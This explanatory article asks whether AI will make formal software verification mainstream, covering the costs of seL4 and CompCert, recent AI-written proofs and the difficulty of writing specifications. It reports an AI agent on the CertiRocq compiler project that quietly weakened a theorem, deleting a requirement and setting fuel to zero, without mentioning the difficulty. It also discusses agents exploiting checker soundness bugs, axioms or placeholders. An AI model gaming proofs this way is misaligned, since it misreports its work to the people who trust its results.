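# Will AI make formal verification of software mainstream? What verification researchers think

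## What it means to prove software correct, what it has cost, and Kleppmann's prediction

Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that a program satisfies a stated property for every possible input. Computer scientists have pursued it since the 1960s, and since about 2009 they have verified software in practical use, including an operating system kernel and a C compiler. But it has remained a specialist pursuit because the proof usually took far more work than writing the program.

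In December 2025, the Cambridge computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI is about to remove the cost of formal verification, which will become an ordinary part of software engineering. Judging his argument requires knowing what a proof about a program consists of and what the best-known proofs cost before AI.

### A proof of one small program

Many search routines use a function that finds the midpoint of two whole numbers. Its implementation, the code a programmer writes, might be (a + b) / 2, rounded down. Its specification is a precise mathematical statement of what the function must do: for all a and b with 0 ≤ a ≤ b ≤ M, it returns the largest whole number no greater than (a + b)/2. M is the largest number the machine can hold, which is 2,147,483,647 for a common 32-bit integer.

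A tester would try some values, such as 3 and 9, which give 6, or 10 and 11, which give 10. These results are correct, as are those for every pair below a million. But the machine adds a and b before it halves the sum, so when both are above roughly 1.07 billion, the sum exceeds M and the answer typically comes out negative. Testing every input is impractical because there are about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs, which would take 73 years at a billion tests a second.

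Anyone who tries to prove the line correct runs into the fault early, because one step of the proof is to show that a + b never exceeds M, and that is false. The usual repair is to compute a + (b − a)/2 instead. Now the proof goes through:

- The difference b − a lies between 0 and b, so the machine can hold it.
- Half of that difference, rounded down, is at most b − a. Adding it to a therefore gives at most b, which the machine can also hold.
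- Since a is a whole number, a + ⌊(b − a)/2⌋ = ⌊(2a + b − a)/2⌋ = ⌊(a + b)/2⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. That is the value in the specification.

A few lines of reasoning have covered every pair of inputs, where a test covers one pair at a time.

Nobody could trust such reasoning on paper for a program of any size. Some verification researchers therefore write it in a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, whose small core, the proof checker, accepts or rejects each proof. Others use an automatic verifier such as Dafny or Verus, which sends the statements that need proving to a solver so that nobody has to write out each proof. But Klein, Andronick and colleagues note in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that even fully automated tools need a good deal of human input, such as facts that stay true throughout a computation.

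The midpoint proof also assumes that the compiler translates the line faithfully, that the processor adds correctly, and that the proof checker has no faults. A proof's trusted base is everything it assumes in this way. Klein and colleagues point out that testing has assumptions too. Software is rarely tested on the machine where it will eventually run, and the tester has to assume that the chosen inputs resemble the real ones.

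A proof's value depends on the property it proves. One could prove only that the midpoint function's result never exceeds M, but a function that always returned a would also satisfy that property. Functional correctness is a much stronger property. It means that a program's behaviour always matches a specification of everything it should do. Even a proof of functional correctness establishes only what its writers stated, which may differ from what they meant, as the seL4 project warns readers of its own proofs.

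### What seL4 cost

The kernel of an operating system is the part that runs with full control of the hardware, and a microkernel is a kernel cut down to the minimum. In 2009, seL4, a microkernel from the Australian research institute NICTA, became the first general-purpose kernel with a complete proof of functional correctness for its C code.

Klein (2009) reports that the team wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel does, 4,900 lines of Isabelle, in about four person-months. They also built a prototype in the language Haskell and translated it automatically into a second, more detailed specification. They then proved that the detailed specification agrees with the abstract one, which took eight person-years (a person-year is one person's work for one year). It took not quite three person-years to prove that the C code agrees with the detailed specification.

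Most of the labour went into invariants, facts about the kernel's data that must hold before and after every call, such as that a reference always points to an object of the expected type. The team proved more than 150. Every operation in the kernel has to preserve every invariant, so a small change can require a lot of extra proof. A new system call that only bundled existing ones needed less than a person-week of extra proof. A new kind of access right changed under 5 percent of the code, but it broke many invariants and took about a person-year.

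The C proof exposed 144 defects in the kernel's C code that ordinary use had missed, many of them typing errors or misreadings of the specification. Student projects and work on a second version of the kernel had already exposed 16 before the proof began in earnest.

People usually say that verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, objects to that summary in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*. He points out that the 200,000 lines include proofs that software generated, and that people wrote 165,000. Only 11 of the 20 person-years went into seL4 itself. The other nine went into research, tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. At 220 working days a year, the two sets of figures compare as follows.

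| | Usual figures | Heiser's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 165,000 |
| Person-years | 20 | 11 |
| Lines of proof per line of C | 23 | 19 |
| Person-days per line of C | 0.51 | 0.28 |

So the proof took about half a working day per line of kernel code on the usual count, and a little over two hours on Heiser's. Klein's breakdown supports the correction, although the 35,000 excluded lines are frameworks and libraries as well as generated proofs, so people wrote some of them too. The project's own page of figures, Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, still describes all 200,000 lines as manually written, and Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, still lists 200,000 lines alongside 11 person-years. *Proof Statistics* also puts the verified part of the kernel at 7,500 lines, because the proof left out the start-up code, and using that count raises Heiser's figure from 0.28 days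 per line to 0.32.

The first team to verify a kernel needed 20 person-years, and Klein expected that the proof for a second kernel, built with the same methods, would take six. He soon raised that estimate to eight to ten in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, where he also put the cost at just under $350 per line for the kernel alone and about $700 with all the exploratory work. He estimated that certification at a high level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, cost about $1,000 per line and gave weaker assurance. But Klein and colleagues also estimated that verification cost about five times as much as good conventional engineering of embedded systems.

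### Why lines of proof per line of code mislead

A low ratio of proof to code may mean that the methods are efficient or that less was proved. Heiser calls the ratio meaningless as a measure of progress. He wrote his post because a peer-reviewed paper had used it that way, listing seL4 at 20 lines of proof per line of code and newer systems at 5 to 15, as if verification had become several times more efficient. His example is a sorting function, but the midpoint function shows the same thing. Proving that it never exceeds M takes two steps, and proving that it returns the exact midpoint takes a third. The code is identical in both cases, and the ratio rises only because the second property is more demanding.

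Heiser's second objection is that a ratio only makes sense between quantities that grow in proportion, and proof and specification do not seem to. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) examined 15,018 lemmas (intermediate theorems used to build a large proof) with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and two other large Isabelle projects. It measured the size of each lemma's statement by the number of distinct definitions in it. Within every project, proof length grew with the square of statement size.

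If the same holds for a whole system, then P = c × S², where P is the size of the proof, S is the size of the specification and c is a constant for the project. Doubling the specification would therefore quadruple the proof. If seL4's specification were 9,800 lines instead of 4,900, its proof would be 660,000 lines instead of 165,000. Related work on seL4 found that effort rises in proportion to the length of a proof, so the 11 person-years would become 44.

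Because proof size grows with the square of specification size, if a specification can be split into two independent halves, each half needs a quarter of the original proof, and the two together need half. Heiser doubts that this could have helped seL4, where almost everything depends on everything else.

He tries the idea on published systems. By proof-to-code ratio, SeKVM, a verified hypervisor (software that runs several operating systems on one machine), is three times as efficient as seL4, with a ratio of 6.4 against 19. But seL4's specification is 2.9 times as long as SeKVM's. Squaring that predicts a proof 8.3 times as long, and seL4's is only 6.9 times as long, so seL4 comes out slightly ahead on this measure.

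Klein and colleagues, several of whom worked on the quadratic finding, describe its limits. The constant c varies widely between projects, and the fit is often much weaker unless one discounts definitions that appear in a statement but never in its proof. When other researchers looked at some 200 entries in a public archive of Isabelle proofs, the pattern held well in only about 50, though software verification was prominent among the best fits. Heiser also assumes that the size of a lemma's statement tracks the size of a system's whole specification, which nobody had yet shown. His intuition is that a system with more state and code has more facts to preserve and more places that could break each one. The figure of 44 person-years is best read as an illustration of how steeply the effort can grow.

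### What CompCert cost

CompCert, a compiler for most of C, is an example of work that does divide into parts. Its purpose, as Xavier Leroy explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (July 2009), is to prevent compiler faults from turning correct programs into incorrect ones, since whatever had been proved about the source code might then no longer hold for the compiled program.

The theorem concerns observable behaviour, meaning whether a program finishes, runs for ever or "goes wrong" (does something the language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array), together with the inputs and outputs along the way. In the version that Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, presented, it amounts to this:

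Whenever the compiler turns a source program p into a compiled program t, and p never goes wrong, every behaviour of t is also a behaviour of p.

A compiler that refused every program would satisfy the theorem, so people have to test whether the actual compiler accepts the programs they care about. The theorem also doesn't cover source programs that go wrong.

In July 2009, Leroy reported that CompCert had taken 42,000 lines of Coq and about three person-years. Roughly three quarters of those lines were proof, and the rest defined the compiler and the languages involved. By 2011 the compiler had grown, and he reported 50,000 lines and four person-years. CompCert had two advantages that seL4 lacked. The 2009 compiler worked in 14 passes, each with its own correctness proof, and running two correct passes in sequence gives a correct compiler almost automatically. A compiler also has, as Leroy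 remarked, a simple specification for such a complicated program.

In 2009, CompCert's trusted base still included the parser, the assembler, the linker, the tools that made CompCert itself executable, and the formal definitions of C and of the processor's language. It also included the proof assistant, which worried Leroy least. His 2011 talk quotes Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr, who had tested compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. Every other compiler they tested produced wrong code at some point, but after about six years of processor time they had found no such error in the then-current version of CompCert.

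### Kleppmann's argument

Kleppmann starts from the usual seL4 figures of 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of C. He adds what he calls a wild guess, that a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs. He concludes that verifying a program makes economic sense when the bugs a proof would remove are expected to cost more than the proof, which is not the case for most software. At $350 per line, a proof for a 10,000-line program costs $3.5 million, and the owner would have to expect those bugs to cause more damage than that. At a hundredth of the price, the threshold would be $35,000. Kleppmann adds that users often bear the cost of bugs, which gives developers even less reason to pay for proofs.

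He expects AI to reverse the comparison, on four premises.

1. AI will soon write proofs without human help, so proofs will become vastly cheaper. In December 2025 a specialist still had to guide the process, but Kleppmann thought it easy to imagine full automation within a few years.
2. The proof checker rejects every bad proof, so AI errors do no harm. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, running tools such as a proof checker and revising its output from their replies. If it invents a false step, the checker turns the proof down and the agent tries again. Kleppmann describes the checker as a small piece of code, itself verified, and considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past it.
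3. Writing a specification is far easier and quicker than writing a proof by hand. It still takes expertise and careful thought, and Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move there. AI agents might help by translating between formal and ordinary language. Subtleties could go missing in translation, a risk he calls manageable.
4. AI-generated code needs proof because human review is too slow. Kleppmann, in *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, a note to his subscribers that same month, observed that people who generate code with AI and then review it carefully by hand save little time overall. With a proof, they could use the code without looking at it.

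Cheaper proofs lower the cost of verification, and the growing amount of code that nobody has read raises the expected cost of bugs. The proof checker lets a developer accept proofs from an unreliable author. How easy specifications are to write matters because people would still have to write them.

Kleppmann concludes that formal verification is likely to go mainstream in the foreseeable future. Developers would state the properties they want and have AI write both the code and the proof. They wouldn't read the code, much as they now ignore the machine code a compiler produces. He suspects the limiting factor will soon be culture, because people will need time to realise that formal methods have become practical.

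## Whether AI has made proofs cheap, and whether the checker can be trusted

Kleppmann's first two premises are that AI will soon write proofs without human help and that a proof checker will reject any proof the AI gets wrong. In 2026, AI agents wrote proofs in days that would have taken experts months, but AI also helped expose faults in two widely used checkers.

### How an AI agent writes a proof

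Suppose an agent has to prove in Lean that the repaired midpoint function, a + (b − a)/2, never returns more than M. The work might go like this:

1. The agent reads the goal and the facts it may assume, which are a ≤ b and b ≤ M.
2. It proposes a first step. Half of b − a is at most b − a, so it is enough to show that a + (b − a) ≤ M. It cites a library lemma about halving.
3. It runs the checker, which reports that no lemma of that name exists.
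4. It searches the library, finds the lemma's real name and runs the checker again. The checker accepts the step and prints the remaining goal, a + (b − a) ≤ M.
5. It simplifies the left side to b and cites the assumption b ≤ M. The checker accepts the proof.

For a longer proof, the agent usually sketches the structure first and puts a placeholder wherever a piece is missing. The checker accepts placeholders with a warning, so the agent can test the structure before it proves the missing pieces.

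In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025), Mike Dodds of the formal methods company Galois suggests that this loop is part of why coding agents turned out to be good at proofs. He was using Claude Code, a general programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. Lean's strictness makes it hard for people to use, but it also means that an agent gets a detailed error message for each mistake.

### Tests on seL4's own proofs

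The seL4 proofs are public, so researchers can hide the proof of a theorem, have a model write a new one and check it in Isabelle. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* using AutoReal, a method for training a small language model on seL4 proofs with an explanation attached to each step. They tested the model on all 660 theorems in ten important files, one from each of the project's categories of proof. The model wrote each proof in one go, without feedback from Isabelle. It proved 341 theorems (51.67 percent) with up to 256 attempts at each, and 37.12 percent with five.

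In the best earlier result on seL4, another team used GPT-4 to prove 27.06 percent of 340 theorems. Zhang and colleagues warn that this figure is hard to compare with AutoReal's because the teams chose their theorems differently. AutoReal's 341 successful proofs were also short, with 670 steps in total, or fewer than two each on average. In the category that connects the kernel's design to its C code, the model proved 13 of 46 theorems.

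*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each proof step in Isabelle as it searches. A small model trained on seL4 proofs suggests 128 next steps for each of the most promising unfinished proofs, and Isabelle runs them all. The system repairs some of the steps that fail, for example by replacing a nonexistent lemma name with the closest real one. It then discards duplicates and any unfinished proof whose remaining goal has a counterexample, ranks the rest by the model's confidence, and repeats the process. If the search fails, the system passes the best unfinished proofs to Sledgehammer, Isabelle's existing tool for sending goals to automatic solvers.

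This system proved 77.6 percent of the test theorems from FVEL, an existing benchmark. But many seL4 theorems have proofs of only a line or two, and counting theorems gives these as much weight as theorems with fifty-line proofs. So he and his colleagues also counted the lines in the original human proofs of the theorems that each method could prove.

| Method | Theorems proved | Share of human proof lines |
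|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer alone | 40.3% | 15.0% |
| He and colleagues' system | 77.6% | 36.2% |

The system replaced a little over a third of the proof text. It succeeded about 20 percent of the time on theorems whose human-written proofs are longer than ten lines.

He and colleagues also report that the system would save a human expert 79.8 percent of the work of writing proofs. To get this figure, they gave the system the first part of each human proof and checked whether it could finish. But 77.6 of the 79.8 percentage points come from theorems the system proved without any human lines, and each theorem again counts equally, however long its proof. Supplying the first half of every human proof raised the success rate only to 79.2 percent, so help at the start of a hard proof made little difference.

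Re-proving is also easier than verifying something new, because somebody has already chosen the definitions, stated the theorems and proved the helper lemmas. Most of the work in seL4 went into invariants, which a model is given when it re-proves the theorems. The statements it has to prove are also nearly all true, whereas the seL4 team repeatedly found that a proof failed because the code was wrong. Zhang and colleagues supplied the definitions and lemmas that each theorem's human proof had used. On a subset of 105 theorems, their trained model proved 57 with this material and 24 without it.

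Both teams used small models, partly because they are cheap to run, so the results don't show the limit of what AI could do in 2026. When He and colleagues ran their search with commercial models, it cost about $4.10 per theorem. At that rate, one attempt at all 29,125 seL4 theorems in the benchmark would cost about $120,000, compared with around $3 million for the original kernel proof at Klein's estimate of $350 per line. But the best version with a commercial model proved only 52 percent of a sample of 200 theorems, and the long proofs, where most of the human work went, are the most likely to remain unproved.

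### Proofs that nobody had written before

Dodds found in 2025 that proving individual theorems was only one part of his work in Lean. He also had to decide which concepts a theory needed, express them in Lean, break large theorems into smaller ones and work out why Lean had rejected something. These tasks interfere with one another. One theorem turned out to be false because of a data type he had chosen much earlier, and he had to rewrite several definitions and proofs to fix it.

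Dodds tested Claude Code on all of these tasks by having it formalise a 2009 paper he co-wrote about programs that run several threads at once. He acted as a project manager and wrote almost no Lean himself. About halfway through the plan, the agent had produced 2,535 lines, roughly half of them proof. Dodds was impressed, but he thought the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand. The most damaging errors were rare conceptual mistakes that produced no error message. The agent wrote these mistakes into comments, later treated the comments as correct, and built more work on them.

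A few months later, Zoe Paraskevopoulou reported a much better result with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026). She is one of the developers of CertiRocq (formerly CertiCoq), a verified compiler for the language of the Rocq proof assistant. One of the compiler's passes names every intermediate result, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let y = g(x), then compute f(y)". She had once tried to prove this pass correct but gave up because the proof was too complex and would take too long.

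The agent also got stuck when she asked it to finish her abandoned attempt. She then told it to start again and imitate the finished proof of a related pass. It stated the theorems, sketched all thirteen cases of the main one with placeholders, and then replaced the placeholders with proofs, sometimes working for hours unattended. The whole proof took about 96 hours.

| | Related proof by experts | Proof by Claude Code |
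|---|---|---|
| Time | Several months | About 96 hours |
| Lines of Rocq | 5,294 | 7,783 |
| Proof technique | Invented for this proof | Adapted from the expert proof |
| Human hours | Not reported | Not measured |

The 96 hours are elapsed time, and Paraskevopoulou supervised between other work without keeping a log. So the experiment shows the calendar time fell from months to days, but it can't show how much the human labour fell. The months the experts spent also included inventing the technique the agent reused. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, a June 2026 report on a similar project, calls the CertiRocq proof "primarily an adaptation story", though it adds that the proof still needed new reasoning.

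Paraskevopoulou describes the result as having no human-authored proof code. That is very nearly true, as she corrected only two commands, in the last ten lines of one file. She also chose what the agent should tackle next, explained some of the reasoning in ordinary language and reviewed the output. She had to point out that the agent's first version of the main theorem lacked a condition needed to combine the cases.

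In *Proofs Promptly*, Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues (2026) describe a wider range of work at Microsoft Research. Their agents built verified data structures for a standard library, translated unverified code into a formal language while working out its specification, and moved existing proofs to new frameworks. Experts described the problems in ordinary language, reviewed the agents' specifications and occasionally supplied a key invariant.

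Three experts finished these projects in two weeks, and Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that the proofs would have taken roughly half a year by hand. If they mean half a year of one person's work, AI cut the labor from about 26 person-weeks to six, roughly a fourfold reduction, and if they mean half a year for all three, the reduction was thirteenfold. Either would be a large saving, but well short of the hundredfold drop in cost that would bring the proof of a 10,000-line program down to $35,000. The estimate is the experts' own, and they call their account anecdotal.

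### Later models, larger proofs and changing code

In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (April 2026), Paraskevopoulou described her work since then. Over a weekend, an agent turned about 45 pages of handwritten proof about a smart-contract language into 4,400 lines of machine-checked proof, and found a small, fixable error in the original. She also lists two projects by other people. Ilya Sergey used AI assistants to write a 39,000-line Lean proof in less than a month about the borrow checker of the Move programming language, the component that controls how programs share data. A Microsoft team verified about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures in weeks, with over 100,000 lines in the proof-oriented language F*. For scale, Anthropic's Lean formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, 65 times the usual figure for the original seL4 proof.

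The developers of F* write in *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* that since late 2025 the promise of AI automation for proofs "has largely become a reality". They have an interest in saying so, but people working with automatic verifiers have had similar results. In *APAS-VERUS*, a Topos Institute talk from July 2026, the speaker reported using AI to implement 121 variants of textbook algorithms and verify them in Verus. Reviewing the code and proofs was now the bottleneck.

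Tobias Philipp supervised a coding agent that wrote 77,700 lines of security software in SPARK, a language designed for verification. Vaughan (2026), summarizing Philipp's paper *The Prover Is the Judge*, reports that supervising the agent cost 20 to 40 times less than verifying by hand would have. This is the largest saving reported among these projects. But the proofs missed several critical defects, so this approach may not provide the same assurance as verifying by hand.

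There is much less evidence on what happens when verified code changes, although software in use changes constantly and each change can break proofs. Paraskevopoulou asked agents to extend the CertiRocq proof to a richer source language, and to prove that programs that run for ever still do so after the compiler pass, which the first version had left out. They managed both, "not without frustration and limitations", and she found GPT-5.4 considerably more effective than Claude for this work. Moving proofs to new frameworks, as Ioannidis and colleagues did, is also a form of repair. But in both projects experts chose the change and supervised it. Nobody in these reports left an agent to keep a large proof up to date while other people edited the code.

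The seL4 proofs would be a demanding test because, as Heiser notes in his 2026 article, they have grown to well over a million lines. At the seL4 Summit (2026), Rob Sison of UNSW Sydney reported on an effort to prove that seL4 prevents programs from leaking information through timing. The work broke many existing correctness proofs until the team rethought its approach.

The people who led the original seL4 verification have not settled whether AI has made proofs cheap. Heiser's article doesn't discuss language models, but he says automatic tools look feasible for small, simple components that run on top of seL4, most of which have fewer than 500 lines. He has doubted that solver-based tools will soon verify a system as complex as seL4 automatically. At the summit, neither his abstract nor those of June Andronick, who worked on the original proof and now heads a company that maintains it,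 mention AI-written proofs. But Martin Dehnel-Wild, whose company Kry10 sells an operating system built on seL4, said AI "is rapidly lowering the barrier to entry".

Kleppmann's first premise has therefore partly come true. An expert with an agent can now produce in days or weeks a proof that used to take months, especially if there is a similar proof to copy. But the work still involves an expert, and most published figures for the time saved are rough estimates by the people who did the work.

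### Whether the checker can be trusted

A soundness bug in a proof checker lets it accept an invalid proof of a false statement. Such a bug is serious because anything follows from a contradiction, so someone who can prove that 0 = 1 can also prove that any program meets any specification.

In early 2026, people using Claude found seven soundness bugs in Rocq, the proof assistant behind CompCert and CertiRocq. In July, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture exposed a soundness bug in Lean, known as bug 14576. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add one when it's odd, you always reach 1.

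These bugs don't mean that CompCert's proof is wrong. A bug endangers a proof only if the proof depends on the faulty part of the checker, and someone writing an honest proof is unlikely to hit on the odd combination of definitions that triggers it. But AI makes such accidents more likely, because an agent keeps trying until the checker accepts something. The system built by He and colleagues tried 7.77 million steps on just 241 theorems that it failed to prove. A false result about a famous conjecture attracts attention at once, but if an agent used the same bug to prove that a network driver never overruns its memory, people might not notice, because the theorem wouldn't surprise them.

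The usual reply is that developers fix soundness bugs quickly once they know about them. Users can then run their old proofs through the corrected checker, and any proof that depended on the bug will fail. This works well for known bugs but offers no protection until someone finds the bug and the developers fix it.

Independent checkers protect against bugs that nobody has found yet. Lean can export a finished proof in a simple form that separate programs, written by other people, can check again. A false proof then passes only if every checker has a fault that lets it through. The protection is weaker if the programs share code, or if their programmers misunderstood the same rule of the logic. Another option is to use a checker that people have examined unusually closely. The cryptographer Bernstein (2026) gives the example of HOL Light, which has survived "particularly intense audits" and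 for which a language model has translated proofs from mathematics textbooks.

Automatic verifiers such as Dafny and Verus require more trust because they normally have no small kernel that rechecks the solver's answer. Users have to trust the solver and the software that translates a program into questions for it, so Kleppmann's argument about a small checker doesn't apply to these tools.

A sound kernel isn't enough either. It would not have prevented a case that the security company Trail of Bits reported in September 2026, which was not a kernel bug. A proof assistant contains a lot of other software, including the part that translates what the user typed into the formal statement that the kernel checks. An agent can also add an axiom, which the checker accepts without proof, or leave a placeholder in a distant file.

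Lean and Rocq both have a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any placeholders left in its proof. A user who sees an unfamiliar entry knows that something is missing. But a proof that exploits a kernel bug may need no extra axioms, so the command may show nothing unusual.

The CertiRocq project ran into a problem that none of these defences address. The agent was trying to prove that a source program which runs for ever still does so after compilation. The standard method gives each program a supply of fuel, which falls with every step. The proof must show that if the source program exhausts its fuel, the compiled program can exhaust at least as much. This compiler pass sometimes shortens a computation, from three steps to two in one simple case, so the requirement fails. The agent deleted the requirement and set the fuel to zero, which made the statement trivial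 to prove, and it didn't report the difficulty. Paraskevopoulou noticed only when a later theorem needed the original version. The weakened theorem was true and its proof was valid, so a second checker would also have accepted it.

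## Whether the specification becomes the main cost

Kleppmann's third premise is that a specification takes far less work than a proof. But even a short specification is easy to get wrong, as Heiser shows with a sorting function in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*. The function should take a list of whole numbers and return the same numbers from smallest to largest. The table builds up a specification one condition at a time and gives, for each condition, a wrong program that satisfies it and all the conditions above it.

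| Condition added | Wrong program that still passes | Its output for [1, 0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| The output is as long as the input | Return the input unchanged | [1, 0, 1] |
| No number is smaller than the one before it | Count up from 0 | [0, 1, 2] |
| Every number in the output occurs in the input | Repeat the smallest number | [0, 0, 0] |
| Every number in the input occurs in the output | List each number once, then fill up with copies of the smallest | [0, 0, 1] |
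| Each number occurs equally often in both lists | None | Only [0, 1, 1] passes |

The last condition makes the ones about length and membership redundant, so a complete specification needs only order and equal counts. Heiser didn't try to write the last condition formally, because he was sure he would get it wrong. He was wrong about the first three conditions in the table, which he writes would be enough if no number appeared twice in the input. A program that repeats the smallest number turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 1, 1], which satisfies all three.

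Everybody agrees what sorting means, but for most software somebody first has to decide what the program should do, such as whether a mailing list should keep a customer who appears twice. Stating that decision formally is a separate skill. For sorting, it includes remembering to require that each item appear as many times in the output as in the input. Then somebody has to check that the formal statement matches what people meant, which is the step Heiser got wrong. A proof checker can't do this, because it only compares the program with the statement.

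### What the specification of seL4 cost

The seL4 team recorded how much effort each part of the project took, which allows a test of Kleppmann's premise. The kernel proof took 11 person-years, 33 times the four person-months spent on the abstract specification. But the team worked out what the kernel should do partly by building the Haskell prototype, which took about two person-years including design, documentation and testing. Setting up the translation from Haskell into the detailed specification took another three person-months. If the prototype and translation work also count as specification, the total is 2.6 person-years, or 19 percent of the combined effort on specification and proof instead of 3 percent.

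The premise holds on either count, but the saving from cheap proofs depends heavily on which is closer. Take a hypothetical project in which specification is 20 percent of the cost and proof is 80 percent. If proofs become a hundred times cheaper, the new cost is:

20 + 80/100 = 20.8 percent of the old cost

If proofs became a hundred times cheaper, a project that spends a fifth of its budget on specification would become about five times cheaper, and specification would make up 96 percent of the remaining cost. For example, a 10,000-line program with a $3.5 million proof and an $875,000 specification would still cost $910,000. Even free proofs would make the project only five times cheaper. For seL4, a hundredfold drop in proof costs would make the work five times cheaper if specification effort is counted broadly and 26 times cheaper if it is counted narrowly.

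Work on the specification and the proof also overlapped. NICTA (2009) reported that the team found about 150 bugs in the specification during verification, about as many as in the C code. Some of the 11 person-years therefore went into repairing the specification, and the team found many faults when a proof failed. An AI agent would run into the same failures, perhaps sooner, but somebody would still have to decide whether the code or the specification was wrong. If both contained the same mistake, the proof would succeed without revealing it.

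Yang, Li and colleagues disagree with Kleppmann. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), they write that specification often takes more effort than verification, but they give no figures for the comparison. Their experts took several person-weeks to write and review specifications for the 164 short programming exercises in the HumanEval benchmark, or only an hour or two per exercise.

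### Software that has no specification

Kernels may be unusually easy to specify. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that a verified version of GCC, a widely used C compiler, would be absurdly expensive, but that people know how to make one because Leroy has already verified a compiler. It says they couldn't start on a verified web browser, because nobody can say formally what a browser should do.

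Most systems have no specification beyond prose, slides, tests and code, each of which covers only part of the system and often contradicts the others. When the company asks its clients for a specification, some produce two slides and others produce 7,000 pages of requirements. Clients who are told that their system violates the specification tend to reply that the violation doesn't matter, or that they changed that part six months ago.

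Galois struggled to specify even the PDF document format, which has a well-maintained standard. Users blame the reader program when a file won't open, so every reader repairs faulty files, and each does so slightly differently. Galois couldn't classify most files in a large collection as good or bad. After several years on a project for DARPA, the US military's research agency, the company had a formal specification that neither matched what real readers do nor settled what they should do. Galois predicts that if proofs become easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck.

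Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised this objection in 1979. They pointed out that requirements are informal and programs are formal, so somebody has to get from one to the other by informal means, a step that no proof can cover.

The objection applies most strongly to proofs of functional correctness. A narrower property can be easy to state even for a system that nobody could specify in full. Galois' own example is the programming language Rust, whose compiler guarantees that programs written in the safe part of the language never misuse memory. Similarly, proving that a web browser never reads past the end of an array doesn't require a full specification of the browser. If proofs become easy to produce, most software could be proved to have narrow properties like these, although a browser with such a proof might still display pages incorrectly.

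Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the testing library Hypothesis, describes a wider problem in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He sees gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality. A proof closes only the gap between specification and implementation. One proposal he criticises would require DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Biologists know too little about human genetics to specify what "safe" means here.

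Hatfield-Dodds values formal verification as one method among several. His library, Hypothesis, doesn't require a full specification. A programmer states a property, and Hypothesis tries many inputs to find one that violates it. Testing also works where there is no good mathematical model. Anyone can time a program on a particular processor, but a proof about the program's speed would need a model of that processor's inner workings.

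But random testing depends on the stated property just as a proof does. If a tester checked only length and order, the program that counts up from 0 would pass every time. A person has to look at one result, the output [0, 1, 2] for the input [1, 0, 1], and see that it's wrong.

### A slow program as the specification

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, offers a partial solution in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, where he writes that "an inefficient program that is obviously correct can serve as its own specification". For sorting, such a program could try every arrangement of the list and return the first one that is in order. Ten numbers have 3.6 million arrangements, so the program is too slow for practical use, but it is easy to see that its answer is right without thinking about how many times each number appears. AI then writes a fast version and proves that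 the two always return the same list.

A slow program used as the specification can also be too strict. If it sorts customers by surname, it will put two customers named Smith in a particular order. A fast program that reverses them fails the proof, even if their order doesn't matter.

De Moura describes a trial on zlib, a widely used compression library. His colleague Kim Morrison had Claude write a readable version in Lean and run it against the library's existing tests. Claude then proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for any input under about a gigabyte. A faster version, with a proof that it matches the readable one, was still in progress.

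The theorem alone is a weak specification, because a pair of programs that copied their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The readable version follows the published format, so it supplies the rest of the specification by defining what compressed data should look like. The theorem also didn't cover the project's archive reader, which had no specification.

Cryptography suits the method because mathematicians have often already defined what the code should compute. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, took some of their specifications from libraries of formal cryptography. They wrote others as simple functions that mirror the Rust code, which is quick but risks copying a mistake from the code into the specification. AI proved some of their theorems, but people still had to design the specifications. Parsers are also good candidates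 if everyone agrees on the grammar, because a slow parser that follows the grammar rule by rule can serve as the specification.

The method doesn't help where no program is obviously correct. Suppose a customer buys three items at a bundle discount and returns one. The shop could refund the item's listed price or a third of what the customer paid. Either rule takes a line or two of code, but somebody in the business has to choose. Much of what matters in a user interface, such as whether people notice a warning, depends on human behaviour that no reference program computes. De Moura himself notes that the specification of a voting system or a medical device encodes values. People still have to choose those values, though writing the specification formally lets them inspect the choice.

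### Specifications written by AI

Kleppmann suggested that AI might help with specifications too. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes an attempt at Succinct, a cryptography company, to formalise 30 pages of new, unreviewed arguments. Claude wrote the Lean proofs largely by itself, and the work exposed a real error in the paper being formalised.

Most of the human time went into the definitions and theorem statements, which needed dozens of rounds of review. Claude couldn't formalise interactive protocols, so people designed that definition. Claude also gave attackers in the model less information than real ones would have, which weakens a security theorem. In addition, it swapped the order of "for every" and "there exists", which is like changing "everyone has a mother" to "someone is everyone's mother". Dalal recommends writing the definitions and statements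 by hand and using AI only for the proofs.

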